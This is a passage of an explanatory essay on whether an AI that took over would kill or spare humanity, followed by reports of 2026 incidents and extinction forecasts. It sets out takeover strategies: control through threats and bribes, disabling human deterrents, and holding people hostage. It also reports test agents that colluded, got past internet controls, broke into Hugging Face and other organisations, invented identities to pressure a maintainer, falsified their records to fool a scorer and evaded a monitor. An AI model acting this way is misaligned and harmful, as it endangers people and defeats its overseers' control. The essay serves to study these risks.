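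Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the two groups in each case had similar abilities, and neither was about to become far more powerful than the other.

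An AI could also trade peacefully until it was strong enough to win with few losses, then use the wealth it had earned to attack. Salib and Goldstein reply that the AI's chance of winning doesn't by itself determine whether it would attack, since peace might still be worth more to it than victory. They would also attach duties to AI rights, and they oppose giving AIs the right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They don't claim that rights would restrain an AI that could easily overpower everyone. If such an AI comes first, they expect humanity to die with or without AI rights.

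### Trade, bees and horses

Peace through trade can last only if people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people might still have something to sell even if AIs become better at every job, because comparative advantage depends on what each side gives up to do a task.

Suppose an hour of an AI's computing time can produce 100 units of research or 10 repairs, while an hour of a person's work can produce 1 unit of research or 2 repairs. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 10 units of research for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only half a unit. If the AI gives the person 5 units of research for each repair, both gain.

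Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that an AI would pay people enough to live on. Salib and Goldstein accept that the argument for trade fails if people use up whatever the AI is short of. An AI short of chips could hire people and pay them in food and electricity, but one short of energy would do better to take the power stations and let people starve.

The "parable of the bees" is more hopeful. In 10,000 BC, some bees warn the others that humans will become powerful enough to wipe them out. Humans do become that powerful, but they protect bees because they need them to pollinate crops. The argument is that a more capable AI would find more ways to cooperate with people or avoid them, as well as more ways to kill them, so greater ability doesn't by itself make killing more likely. But greater ability would also make people easier to replace, just as humans might take less care of bees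 if a cheap machine could pollinate crops better.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would be in that position. They answer the trade argument on their book's website, in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* After cars arrived, the number of horses fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. A few horses remained useful, and people kept others because they liked them. They argue that a superintelligence could get more from people's matter and energy by using them for something else. On another page, they argue that an AI wouldn't need to keep people for their different perspectives, because it could design a much more varied set of AI minds.

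A rough calculation supports their point about energy. At Bangladesh's population density, each person has about 770 square metres of land. If sunlight there averages 200 watts per square metre and solar panels capture a fifth of it, panels on that land would produce about 30 kilowatts, enough to run around 30 AI chips at a kilowatt each. If land were scarce, a person would have to be worth more to the AI than those 30 chips for it to leave them the land. While there are still empty deserts, though, the AI could build there first and go on trading with people elsewhere.

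The comparison with horses fits people who have already lost their power better than people who still have some. Horses couldn't own land, go on strike or shut down the car factories. An 80% fall in the human population would also leave about 1.6 billion people alive, which would be the worst disaster in history but not extinction.

### Control as a cheaper strategy than killing

Between a fair deal and extermination, a capable AI could also use threats, bribes and persuasion to take control of everything it cared about and leave most people alive. In the first example, war is worth 0.85 to the AI. If it could get 0.97 through control and leave people 0.03 to live on, it would have no reason to fight. The Existential Risk Observatory similarly argued that RAND should have considered an AI that took control first.

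Control could take much less effort than killing everyone because the AI would need to influence only the people who run governments, armies and companies, rather than reach all 8.2 billion people. Bribery and persuasion might not reveal that an AI was behind them. Threats probably would, so they would make more sense once people could no longer switch the AI off.

People also resist less if they expect to live. If they had nothing to lose, they might wreck the AI's power stations and data centres. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a retreating army burning its own crops. They suggest people might set up a system in advance that would destroy resources the AI values if it took over. In the first example, raising the AI's cost of war from 0.05 to 0.15 would lower the smallest share it would accept from 0.85 to 0.75. But such a system could go off by accident, and the AI would have a strong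 reason to disable it before doing anything else.

Finally, control is easier to reverse than extermination. An AI that has subdued people can still kill them later, but it can't bring them back if it then discovers that it needed them. This matters most while the AI still depends on human labour.

An AI might give up on controlling people mainly because they could build a rival. Suppose killing everyone carries a one-time 5% risk of defeat, while controlling people carries a 0.1% risk each year that they build an AI able to overthrow it. The total risk from control reaches 5% after about 51 years and 63% after 1,000 years. An AI that cared about the distant future would prefer to kill everyone if it couldn't lower the yearly risk.

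But it probably could. If the yearly risk halved every ten years as the AI grew stronger, the total risk would never exceed about 1.5%. The AI also wouldn't have to kill people to stop them from building a rival. It could seize the few factories that make advanced chips and watch the large data centres. This would be much harder if people could build a dangerous rival on ordinary computers, because the AI would then have to watch nearly everyone.

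Control may also fail for an AI with little time. If its developers are about to shut it down, it may not have years to win people over, although it would probably also be too weak to kill everyone.

Even an AI that decided to kill people to prevent them from building a rival AI could stop well short of extinction, since a few thousand survivors on remote islands couldn't build an advanced chip factory for generations.

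## Whether an AI that had won would leave people alive

An AI that had won outright would no longer have to hide from people, bargain with them or fear their weapons. If its machines could maintain themselves, it wouldn't need human workers either. Whether anyone survived would then depend mostly on what the AI wanted and what it would give up by sparing people.

### The cost of sparing Earth

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an indifferent superintelligence would use Earth's biosphere as well as the rest of space if doing so yielded more energy than it consumed. The extra energy would let it expand slightly sooner and so reach a few more galaxies. He is responding to the claim, sometimes made by optimists, that space is so large that a superintelligence would have no reason to bother with Earth.

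Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, makes the same point about sunlight. An AI that enclosed the sun could leave a gap so that light still reached Earth. Earth has a radius of about 6.37 × 10^6 metres and is about 1.5 × 10^11 metres from the sun, so its share of the sunlight is

π(6.37 × 10^6)² / 4π(1.5 × 10^11)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light. The same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is $77. Arnault would hardly miss $77, but he wouldn't necessarily send it to a stranger.

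In a comment on Soares's essay, Christiano guesses that killing people would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. For the AI, the main drawback of sparing them is delay. An AI that built industry as fast as it could would wreck the climate, and Christiano guesses that keeping Earth habitable would slow it down by "more like a month than a year".

A delay is costly because the universe is expanding, which gradually carries distant galaxies out of reach. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the resources an AI could reach shrink steadily and would all be gone in 10 billion years. Then

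share lost = length of delay / 10 billion years

A year's delay would reduce what the AI could gain by one part in 10 billion, and a month's delay would reduce it by one part in 120 billion. Both losses are within Christiano's range.

Greenblatt also estimates that preserving Earth would take well below a billionth of the AI's resources, but he points out that the AI could keep people alive with even fewer. It could boil the oceans and keep people in shelters. It could also scan their brains and run them as digital copies, which might take a trillionth of its resources or less. An AI that cared only slightly about people might choose one of these options.

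Soares also argued that an AI would have reason to kill people because they might build a rival superintelligence. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make this danger negligible using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter on the essay thinks the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human.

If sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources, even a very weak preference for doing so could be enough to save them. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and Christiano notes that people willingly spend far more on protecting the environment, or on honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

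Yudkowsky agrees that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, but says the argument depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Soares likewise says his argument covers only an AI that doesn't care about people at all. The two sides therefore agree about what such an AI would do, but disagree about how likely an AI is not to care at all. Soares thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it completely. Christiano could understand someone putting the chance that an AI cares slightly at 50%, but not at 10%.

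The argument depends on the AI wanting to expand. An AI content with a few power stations would have little reason to damage Earth. Yudkowsky thinks such an AI wouldn't be the last, because if a company's AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt's 2025 notes for Redwood Research, which assume that a takeover has already happened, put numbers on this disagreement. He starts with the chance that industrial expansion would kill people:

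1. He thinks it is about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else would reward them for it.
2. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, for example because the AIs were in a hurry. That leaves a 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% chance that a small motive exists and is enough.
3. He gives a 30% chance that the AIs would care much more, enough to give up over a thousandth of their resources. This would usually overcome the problems in step 2, so he lowers the 20% to about 15%, and the result rises to 0.85 × 0.85 = 72%.
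4. The AIs might not want to expand quickly, which raises the figure a little further, to about 75%.

This leaves a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Greenblatt adds a 4% chance that the AIs cause extinction because they actively want to kill people. He adds another 5% for the takeover itself, since killing people might help the AIs win or keep power.

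The three figures add up to 24%, which he rounds to about 25%. The 5% applies only if industry doesn't kill everyone, so the exact total is closer to 23%, but the inputs are too rough for the difference to matter.

Greenblatt then estimates that if humanity doesn't go extinct, about 35% of people die on average. The expected share of people killed is therefore

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

or about half. This is an average over very different outcomes, including some in which everyone dies and others in which almost nobody does.

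These numbers are Greenblatt's judgements, and he calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative. Other people's guesses differ. One commenter on Soares's essay estimated that if an AI takes over, there is a 50% chance it kills more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that it then kills everyone, which implies a 33% chance of extinction. The commenter later added that both outcomes now seemed notably less likely.

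The estimate depends most on the 85% in step 1. A reader of Greenblatt's notes found the reasoning sensible but put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. If 12% replaces 85%, the chance that a motive exists and is enough falls to about 10%, and industrial expansion would then have roughly a 90% chance of killing most or all of humanity.

### Why an AI might care a little

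Training is the most obvious reason an AI might care about people. Developers train today's AI systems on huge amounts of human writing and reward them for being helpful, so some trace of human values might remain even in an AI that had turned against its developers. Christiano argues that preferences form in messy ways, and that there are many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it.

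The objection is that the AI might care about something that only resembles people. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something "kinda like humans", but he thinks it might build an improved imitation and let the originals die. Greenblatt's sceptical reader imagines crude simulated humans who praise the AI all day. People have protected some wolves as they are and bred others into pugs. An AI that cared about what existing people wanted wouldn't replace them, since few would agree to it. But nobody knows whether the values left over from training would include that concern.

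The AI might also spare people because someone else, such as an alien civilisation it met later, would reward it for doing so. Greenblatt thinks this could be enough even if only a tiny fraction of other civilisations would devote many resources to it. His reader is doubtful, because the aliens would have to care about humans in particular and not be satisfied with a trillion happy beings somewhere else.

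In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares concedes that the AI might scan human brains and sell the scans to aliens, who might give the copies somewhere to live. But the people would have died first, and their copies would depend on the aliens' competence and compassion. A stored scan is not a living human, so this would still be extinction in the strict sense.

Some writers extend the idea to "acausal trade", in which two parties that can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do. If there are other versions of history in which humanity kept control of its AI, people there might reward AIs that they expected to spare humans in worlds like ours. Soares objects that an AI would accept such a deal only if it gained by it. He doubts that the people offering the reward would choose to save us, because they could spend their resources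 on many other things, such as "giant gold obelisks", or use fewer resources to help civilisations in worlds where friendly AIs were already in charge.

### Doubt about being in a simulation

Matolcsi (2024) makes the most concrete proposal of this kind in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He suggests that if humanity keeps control, its descendants should run many realistic simulations of societies that are about to build a powerful AI. Whenever an AI took over in a simulation and left the humans alone, the descendants would give it ten real planets. An AI that took over our world couldn't rule out being in one of these simulations, so it might spare people in the hope of a reward.

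Let *p* be the probability that the AI is in such a simulation. Sparing Earth gains it ten planets with probability *p* and costs it one planet with probability 1 − *p*, so sparing Earth pays if

10*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/11 ≈ 9%

However, sparing people may mean giving up far more than one planet. If the AI could eventually reach 10 billion galaxies, each with 100 billion stars, a month's delay would put about a twelfth of a galaxy, or eight billion stars, out of its reach. An AI that valued every star equally would want a much larger reward. A civilisation that owned billions of galaxies could provide one, but the AI would have to expect it to do so. The offer would work better on an AI that only wanted to survive or finish a limited task, and Matolcsi thinks humanity could get better terms from such an AI.

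Soares argues that a superintelligence could tell when it was in the real world, for instance from the way real stock markets reacted to its trades. He also sees no particular reason to think simulators would reward kindness rather than something else, such as filling the universe with molecular corkscrews. Matolcsi replies that the AI would have to commit to sparing people before it was clever enough to tell whether its world was real. He also thinks humanity's descendants would have at least as much reason as anyone to simulate Earth.

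Soares also objects that humanity may succeed in too few worlds to buy its survival in the others. If success depended on 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, humanity would succeed in only one world in 2^75, or about 4 × 10^22. People in the successful worlds would then struggle to buy even one star for each failed world. Matolcsi believes humanity's chances are far better than that.

The proposal relies on an AI reasoning in one particular way about a situation no AI has faced, so it gives little reason for confidence. It also would not help people who died during the takeover, and Matolcsi doesn't claim it is a sure defence.

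### People as information or insurance

A commenter on Soares's essay points out that an AI might spare humans because they could be useful for science, or because it would be uncertain how other powerful beings would respond if it killed people. For example, it might study people to predict how other evolved species behave, or keep them alive in case it met a stronger civilisation that punished AIs for killing their makers.

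These motives don't require keeping eight billion people alive. A few thousand in a reserve would probably be enough for research, and detailed records might do almost as well. An AI with only these motives might therefore kill nearly everyone without driving humanity extinct.

An AI could also have promised to protect people before it won. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word, and that it would have no reason to devote a substantial fraction of the universe to people. But sparing people takes only a tiny fraction of the universe, so an AI that cared about them slightly might do it without having promised anything.

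### When slight concern isn't enough

The estimate of a billionth assumes a patient AI. If an AI discounts everything it hopes to gain by a fraction *r* for each year of delay, it loses about *r*/12 of that value by waiting a month. At 5% a year, which would be fairly patient for a person, the loss is about one part in 240. The loss exceeds one part in a million once the rate is above 0.0012% a year. An AI could therefore be thousands of times more patient than most people and still lose far more from a month's delay than Christiano's range suggests.

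Greenblatt's partial answer is that impatient AIs are less likely to take over in the first place. If a takeover took years, it would be worth much less to an impatient AI, so the AI would be more willing to accept a deal from people.

An AI competing with other AIs could lose even more by protecting people. Suppose two AIs each control half of all industry, which doubles every year. If one pauses for a month to protect people, its share falls from 50% to about 48.6%, a loss of 1.4% of the total, or 14 million times as much as a billionth. If the larger side can then defeat the smaller one, the AI that paused might lose everything. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

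The AIs might avoid this by agreeing not to damage Earth, and Greenblatt treats races as a problem only if the AIs can't coordinate. Soares, though more pessimistic overall, sees less danger here. He doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, one of the main threats to people largely disappears, and their survival depends on the preferences of the winning AI.

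Another objection is that an AI that cares slightly about people might still leave them nothing, because it compares absolute amounts instead of fractions. Suppose it values humanity's survival as much as one star. If sparing people requires giving up eight billion stars, it will kill them, even though it would otherwise prefer them to live. The outcome would be different if the AI had so many stars that it placed almost no value on a few billion more, or if it reserved a fixed fraction of its resources for minor goals.

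Nobody knows which kind of preferences a superintelligence would have. Greenblatt's estimate assumes the AI would be willing to give up a tiny fraction of its resources even when that fraction is enormous in absolute terms. People are often willing to do this, and many would refuse to wipe out an alien species to gain an extra galaxy. But people also get used to wealth and lose interest in having more, and an AI might not.

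Yudkowsky adds that even if Arnault spent his fortune on random $77 purchases, he could make fewer than three billion of them, and there are many more things than that to buy. By the same reasoning, a minor goal chosen at random is unlikely to be humanity's survival. But people wouldn't be a random subject for an AI they had built and trained on their own writing, which weakens the argument.

A winning AI might intend to spare people but never act on it. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to their other work. He thinks an AI running an enormous industrial expansion might be better at this, so he considers such neglect plausible but unlikely.

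### If the AI is hostile

An AI that had won would need few resources either to spare people or to kill them, so even a tiny preference would decide which it did, as Christiano recognises. If it wanted people dead, it wouldn't spare them even if doing so took no resources at all. After a complete victory, it could keep searching for survivors for centuries without risking much.

Other hostile AIs would attack people only because they were in the way, and that motive would be much weaker after victory. If people could no longer build a rival or damage anything important, such an AI would have little more reason to kill them than an indifferent one would. The argument that sparing people would take few resources would then apply again, and slight concern for them could save whoever was still alive.

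An AI that wanted people dead as an end in itself would be far more dangerous. Greenblatt thinks such an AI could arise because people feature so prominently in training that it might develop strong preferences about them. He considers this unlikely, since an AI that reflected on its aims would probably care about something less specific than the people who happened to be alive. He estimates an 8% chance that such motives would cause many deaths and a 4% chance that they would cause extinction.

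Those figures cover how often such a motive would appear and how much damage it would do, but not how people would fare if it did appear. Most of Greenblatt's overall 25% comes from AIs that don't want anyone dead, so it is the wrong number to use if we assume the AI wants people dead. Under that assumption, extinction would be very likely unless the AI wanted something else more, such as a large payment from another civilisation.

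Other kinds of hostility could give an AI a reason to keep people alive. An AI that wanted people to suffer would need them alive, as would one that valued human obedience for its own sake. An AI that only wanted work done would replace people with machines. An AI might also keep people alive but rewire their brains so that everyone approved of it, which Greenblatt would count as death.

If another civilisation cared about humans, its concern might persuade an AI to protect them, but it could also give an AI a reason to torture them. The AI could hold people hostage and threaten to hurt them unless that civilisation met its demands. Greenblatt thinks threats of this kind would probably lead to outcomes worse than death.

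Soares argues that sufficiently good reasoners refuse to give in to threats, because giving in invites more of them. If the other civilisation had such a policy and the AI knew it, the AI would gain nothing by hurting its hostages. That would protect people from an AI that would hurt them only to win concessions, but not from one that wanted them to suffer anyway.

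## What tests and incidents with present AI systems show

Researchers can study what existing AI systems do, but not yet how an AI would treat people after a takeover. Some of the evidence comes from experiments on whether AI helps people with dangerous biology. The rest comes mainly from incidents in 2026 in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into computers without permission or tried to deceive real people.

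### A laboratory trial with beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little hands-on experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus.

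Hong and colleagues randomly assigned half the participants to use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show whether AI helped or hindered, since two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

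The trial was also too small to rule out a useful amount of help. Hong and colleagues had expected completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They later calculated that, because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

They then pooled the results from all five tasks, which they hadn't originally planned to do, and estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made people somewhat less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely. People with AI did get further on average, and more of them completed each intermediate step than people without AI for 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

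Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. They also found that 2026 models give more accurate advice, so a new trial might show a larger benefit, but nobody seems to have published a comparable one with 2026 models.

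Even a large benefit would cover only part of what an attacker needs. The laboratory provided the equipment and materials, and the participants did separate tasks instead of completing a whole project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

### People who already have the skills

AI may help experts more than beginners, because experts can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discussed expert users in its June 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos 5. Assessing its own product, the company said the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but judged that it hadn't crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

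The security researcher Filippa Lentzos says AI amplifies skilled users' existing expertise but doesn't remove the need for it, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian.

Digi24 reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which researchers had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. Anthropic banned the accounts, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the cases don't show that anyone was trying to make a weapon.

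A hostile AI that needed human helpers would have no reason to choose beginners. The findings about skilled users are therefore more relevant to extinction than the trial is, although the evidence for them is weaker.

### Viruses designed with AI

AI has also helped to design viruses. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced the first complete working genome composed with the help of generative AI. Sixteen of the designs became viruses that infected and killed *E. coli* bacteria. Viruses of this kind infect bacteria, not people, and scientists hope to use them to treat infections.

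This shows that an AI can propose a whole genome that works, which is different from helping a beginner follow a known procedure. But human scientists chose the goal, made the viruses and tested them. The test was also simple, because a virus either kills bacteria in a dish or doesn't. Scientists can't use a dish to learn how a disease would spread through a population that was trying to avoid it, so success with bacteria is weak evidence about whether an AI could design a pandemic.

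Small amounts of help could compound if AI improved every stage of an attack. If an attack had five independent stages and AI made success at each 1.4 times as likely, the whole attack would be 1.4^5 ≈ 5.4 times as likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues didn't find such compounding, since they estimated that AI made completing all three core tasks only about 1.3 times as likely. The chance of success also depends on what it was without AI. If it was one in a billion, a 5.4-fold increase would raise it to only about one in 190 million.

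Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a biological weapons project, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main model involved was one OpenAI used only for internal research. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and acted against the goals of their assigned tasks.

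OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking ability. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and the agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check. People had first thought the agents were trying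 to steal the answers, as Fortune (2026) reported in July.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined the attack because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they tended to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

Of 533 agents already in contact with the group before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Plans to control AI by having some systems watch others might fail if the monitors were similar agents that were just as willing to help.

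Many agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records investigators examined contained falsifications, all small. When the agents wrote down a reason, it was always to fool the automatic scorer rather than people.

OpenAI had time to notice a problem before its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company found that the behaviour behind the intrusion had emerged more than two months earlier, and concluded that its alignment work had failed as much as its security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and that the agents also got into other organisations' systems.

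### Incidents in other tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident later the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Agents running Mythos 5 took 17, and agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

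In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's human maintainer, who refused to accept the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of trying to complete the task. Some agents had faulty instructions that made the exercise seem impossible by permitted means, but others overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

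Ten of 122 runs is about 8%, but that figure shouldn't be applied to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, and a single agent took most of the 19 actions in one long effort. AISI also couldn't tell how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The company therefore thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

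Anthropic's later assessment was harsher and added a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to risk harm to finish their tasks. It also admitted relying too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

In some experiments, Anthropic restarted the models partway through an incident and changed what they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous. An older model, Opus 4.7, attacked significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

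Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so the experiment can't show how they would behave if the harm were real.

Meta and Google have disclosed breaches as well.

### Why this isn't evidence of a wish to harm people

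The investigators found agents pursuing test scores and assigned tasks. Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the exercise in its four incidents. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". If the agents had wanted to hurt people, some of them would probably have done damage that had nothing to do with their tasks, and none of the investigators reports such damage.

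The evidence has limits. A model's written reasoning can leave out or misrepresent what drives its behaviour, which is why Anthropic revised its first account. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine whether the OpenAI agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also had too many records to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

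Anthropic found no coordination between agents or attempts to escape oversight in its own incidents, but that finding doesn't cover AISI's exercise, in which an agent running on Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others. Anthropic plans to assess those runs separately.

The absence of malice is only partly reassuring, because a hostile AI might bear people no malice and still treat them as obstacles. The agent that invented people to pressure a software maintainer treated the maintainer this way, though its goal was only to get the maintainer's approval.

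Barnett and colleagues complained that theories of AI doom make no testable predictions about present systems. The incidents provide some of the evidence they asked for, since they support the claim that capable agents will sometimes break rules and deceive people to reach a goal, even when they recognise that doing so is wrong. But people had set the tasks that these agents were trying to complete, so the incidents don't support the further claim that AIs will develop goals of their own that conflict with human survival.

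The investigators disagree about how alarming these incidents are. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one people get. Anthropic considers its own incidents serious but doesn't think they reveal a new kind of misalignment. It reports that its new monitors, which can block an agent while it is working, reliably catch such behaviour. But another monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led that monitor to treat the environment as a simulation.

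### How far this is from extinction

The 2026 incidents provide no evidence that an AI aimed to cause human extinction, but they are relevant to RAND's other requirements of physical control, deception and independence from human maintainers.

The agents had very little physical control. They acted through computers, and access to a company's servers doesn't provide a laboratory, a factory or capable robots. AISI's agent needed a person's approval even to add its code to the software project.

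The evidence of deception is much stronger. Agents invented identities, falsified records and kept going for days. Some breaches went unnoticed for a long time. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach hadn't detected theirs, and Anthropic didn't find the January incident until August. But nobody had been looking in that case, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide the evidence. The AISI agent's deception failed against one careful maintainer. An AI preparing to kill everyone would have to deceive people who were searching for such a plan, and would probably have to keep doing so for years.

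The agents also depended completely on computers that people owned and maintained. Early on 12 July, many of the runs involved in the Hugging Face attack ended at once, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators had identified. The attack soon slowed, partly for that reason and partly because it wasn't producing useful information about the scorer.

AI systems are becoming more independent in AI research. METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the company's models had made about two years' worth of progress in one year, mostly because of help from AI. Human researchers were still in control, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

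METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can't easily check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

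An AI that could do all this research alone would still need people to make its chips and run its power stations. But it could improve its own abilities, including its ability to deceive people, without waiting for robots to take over that work.

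## Surveys and forecasts of extinction

Several groups have asked AI researchers and experienced forecasters to estimate the probability of human extinction, which none of the 2026 incidents shows. The median estimates in the main surveys range from 0.38% to 10%, partly because the surveys had different respondents and covered different events.

### The Persuasion Tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. About half of its 169 participants were experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons or other risks. The rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods.

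The tournament counted an event as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive, and as a catastrophe if it killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The 5,000 threshold is close to the number of people Vermeer thought could revive the species. The table gives each group's median probability for the period up to 2100.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that risk |
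| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens cause a catastrophe | 0.8% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens cause extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

Dividing each extinction figure by the catastrophe figure above it gives a rough estimate, because the figures are medians, of how likely each group thought a catastrophe was to kill nearly everyone. For AI, the result is 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts, so they differed mainly about how likely an AI catastrophe was. For engineered pathogens, it is about 1% for the superforecasters and 33% for the experts, so most of their disagreement was about whether a catastrophic plague would kill nearly everyone.

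The pathogen forecasts covered weapons used by states and other groups, so they say little about a plague designed by a superintelligence.

In a later survey, the superforecasters estimated the probability of extinction by AI on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, or something similarly transformative, would arrive by 2070. Their median rose from 0.225% to 1%, so doubts about whether such AI would arrive explain only part of their low estimates.

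### The reasons people gave and the effect of debate

The forecasters who thought extinction unlikely mainly argued that killing the last people would be extremely hard. Millions of people live in remote places, and an AI would have little reason to spend the considerable resources needed to reach them. This argument is weaker against an AI with its own factories, and it doesn't apply to takeover.

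Many superforecasters also suspected that AI was in another round of hype, like earlier ones that had ended in disappointment. One participant guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different expectations of how powerful AI would become. He was most persuasive with someone who thought nobody knew how an AI could understand causality. That person became less sure of this after he pointed them to existing work on the subject.

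Such successes were rare. The tournament put people in teams and offered prizes for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the two groups were supposed to converge. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

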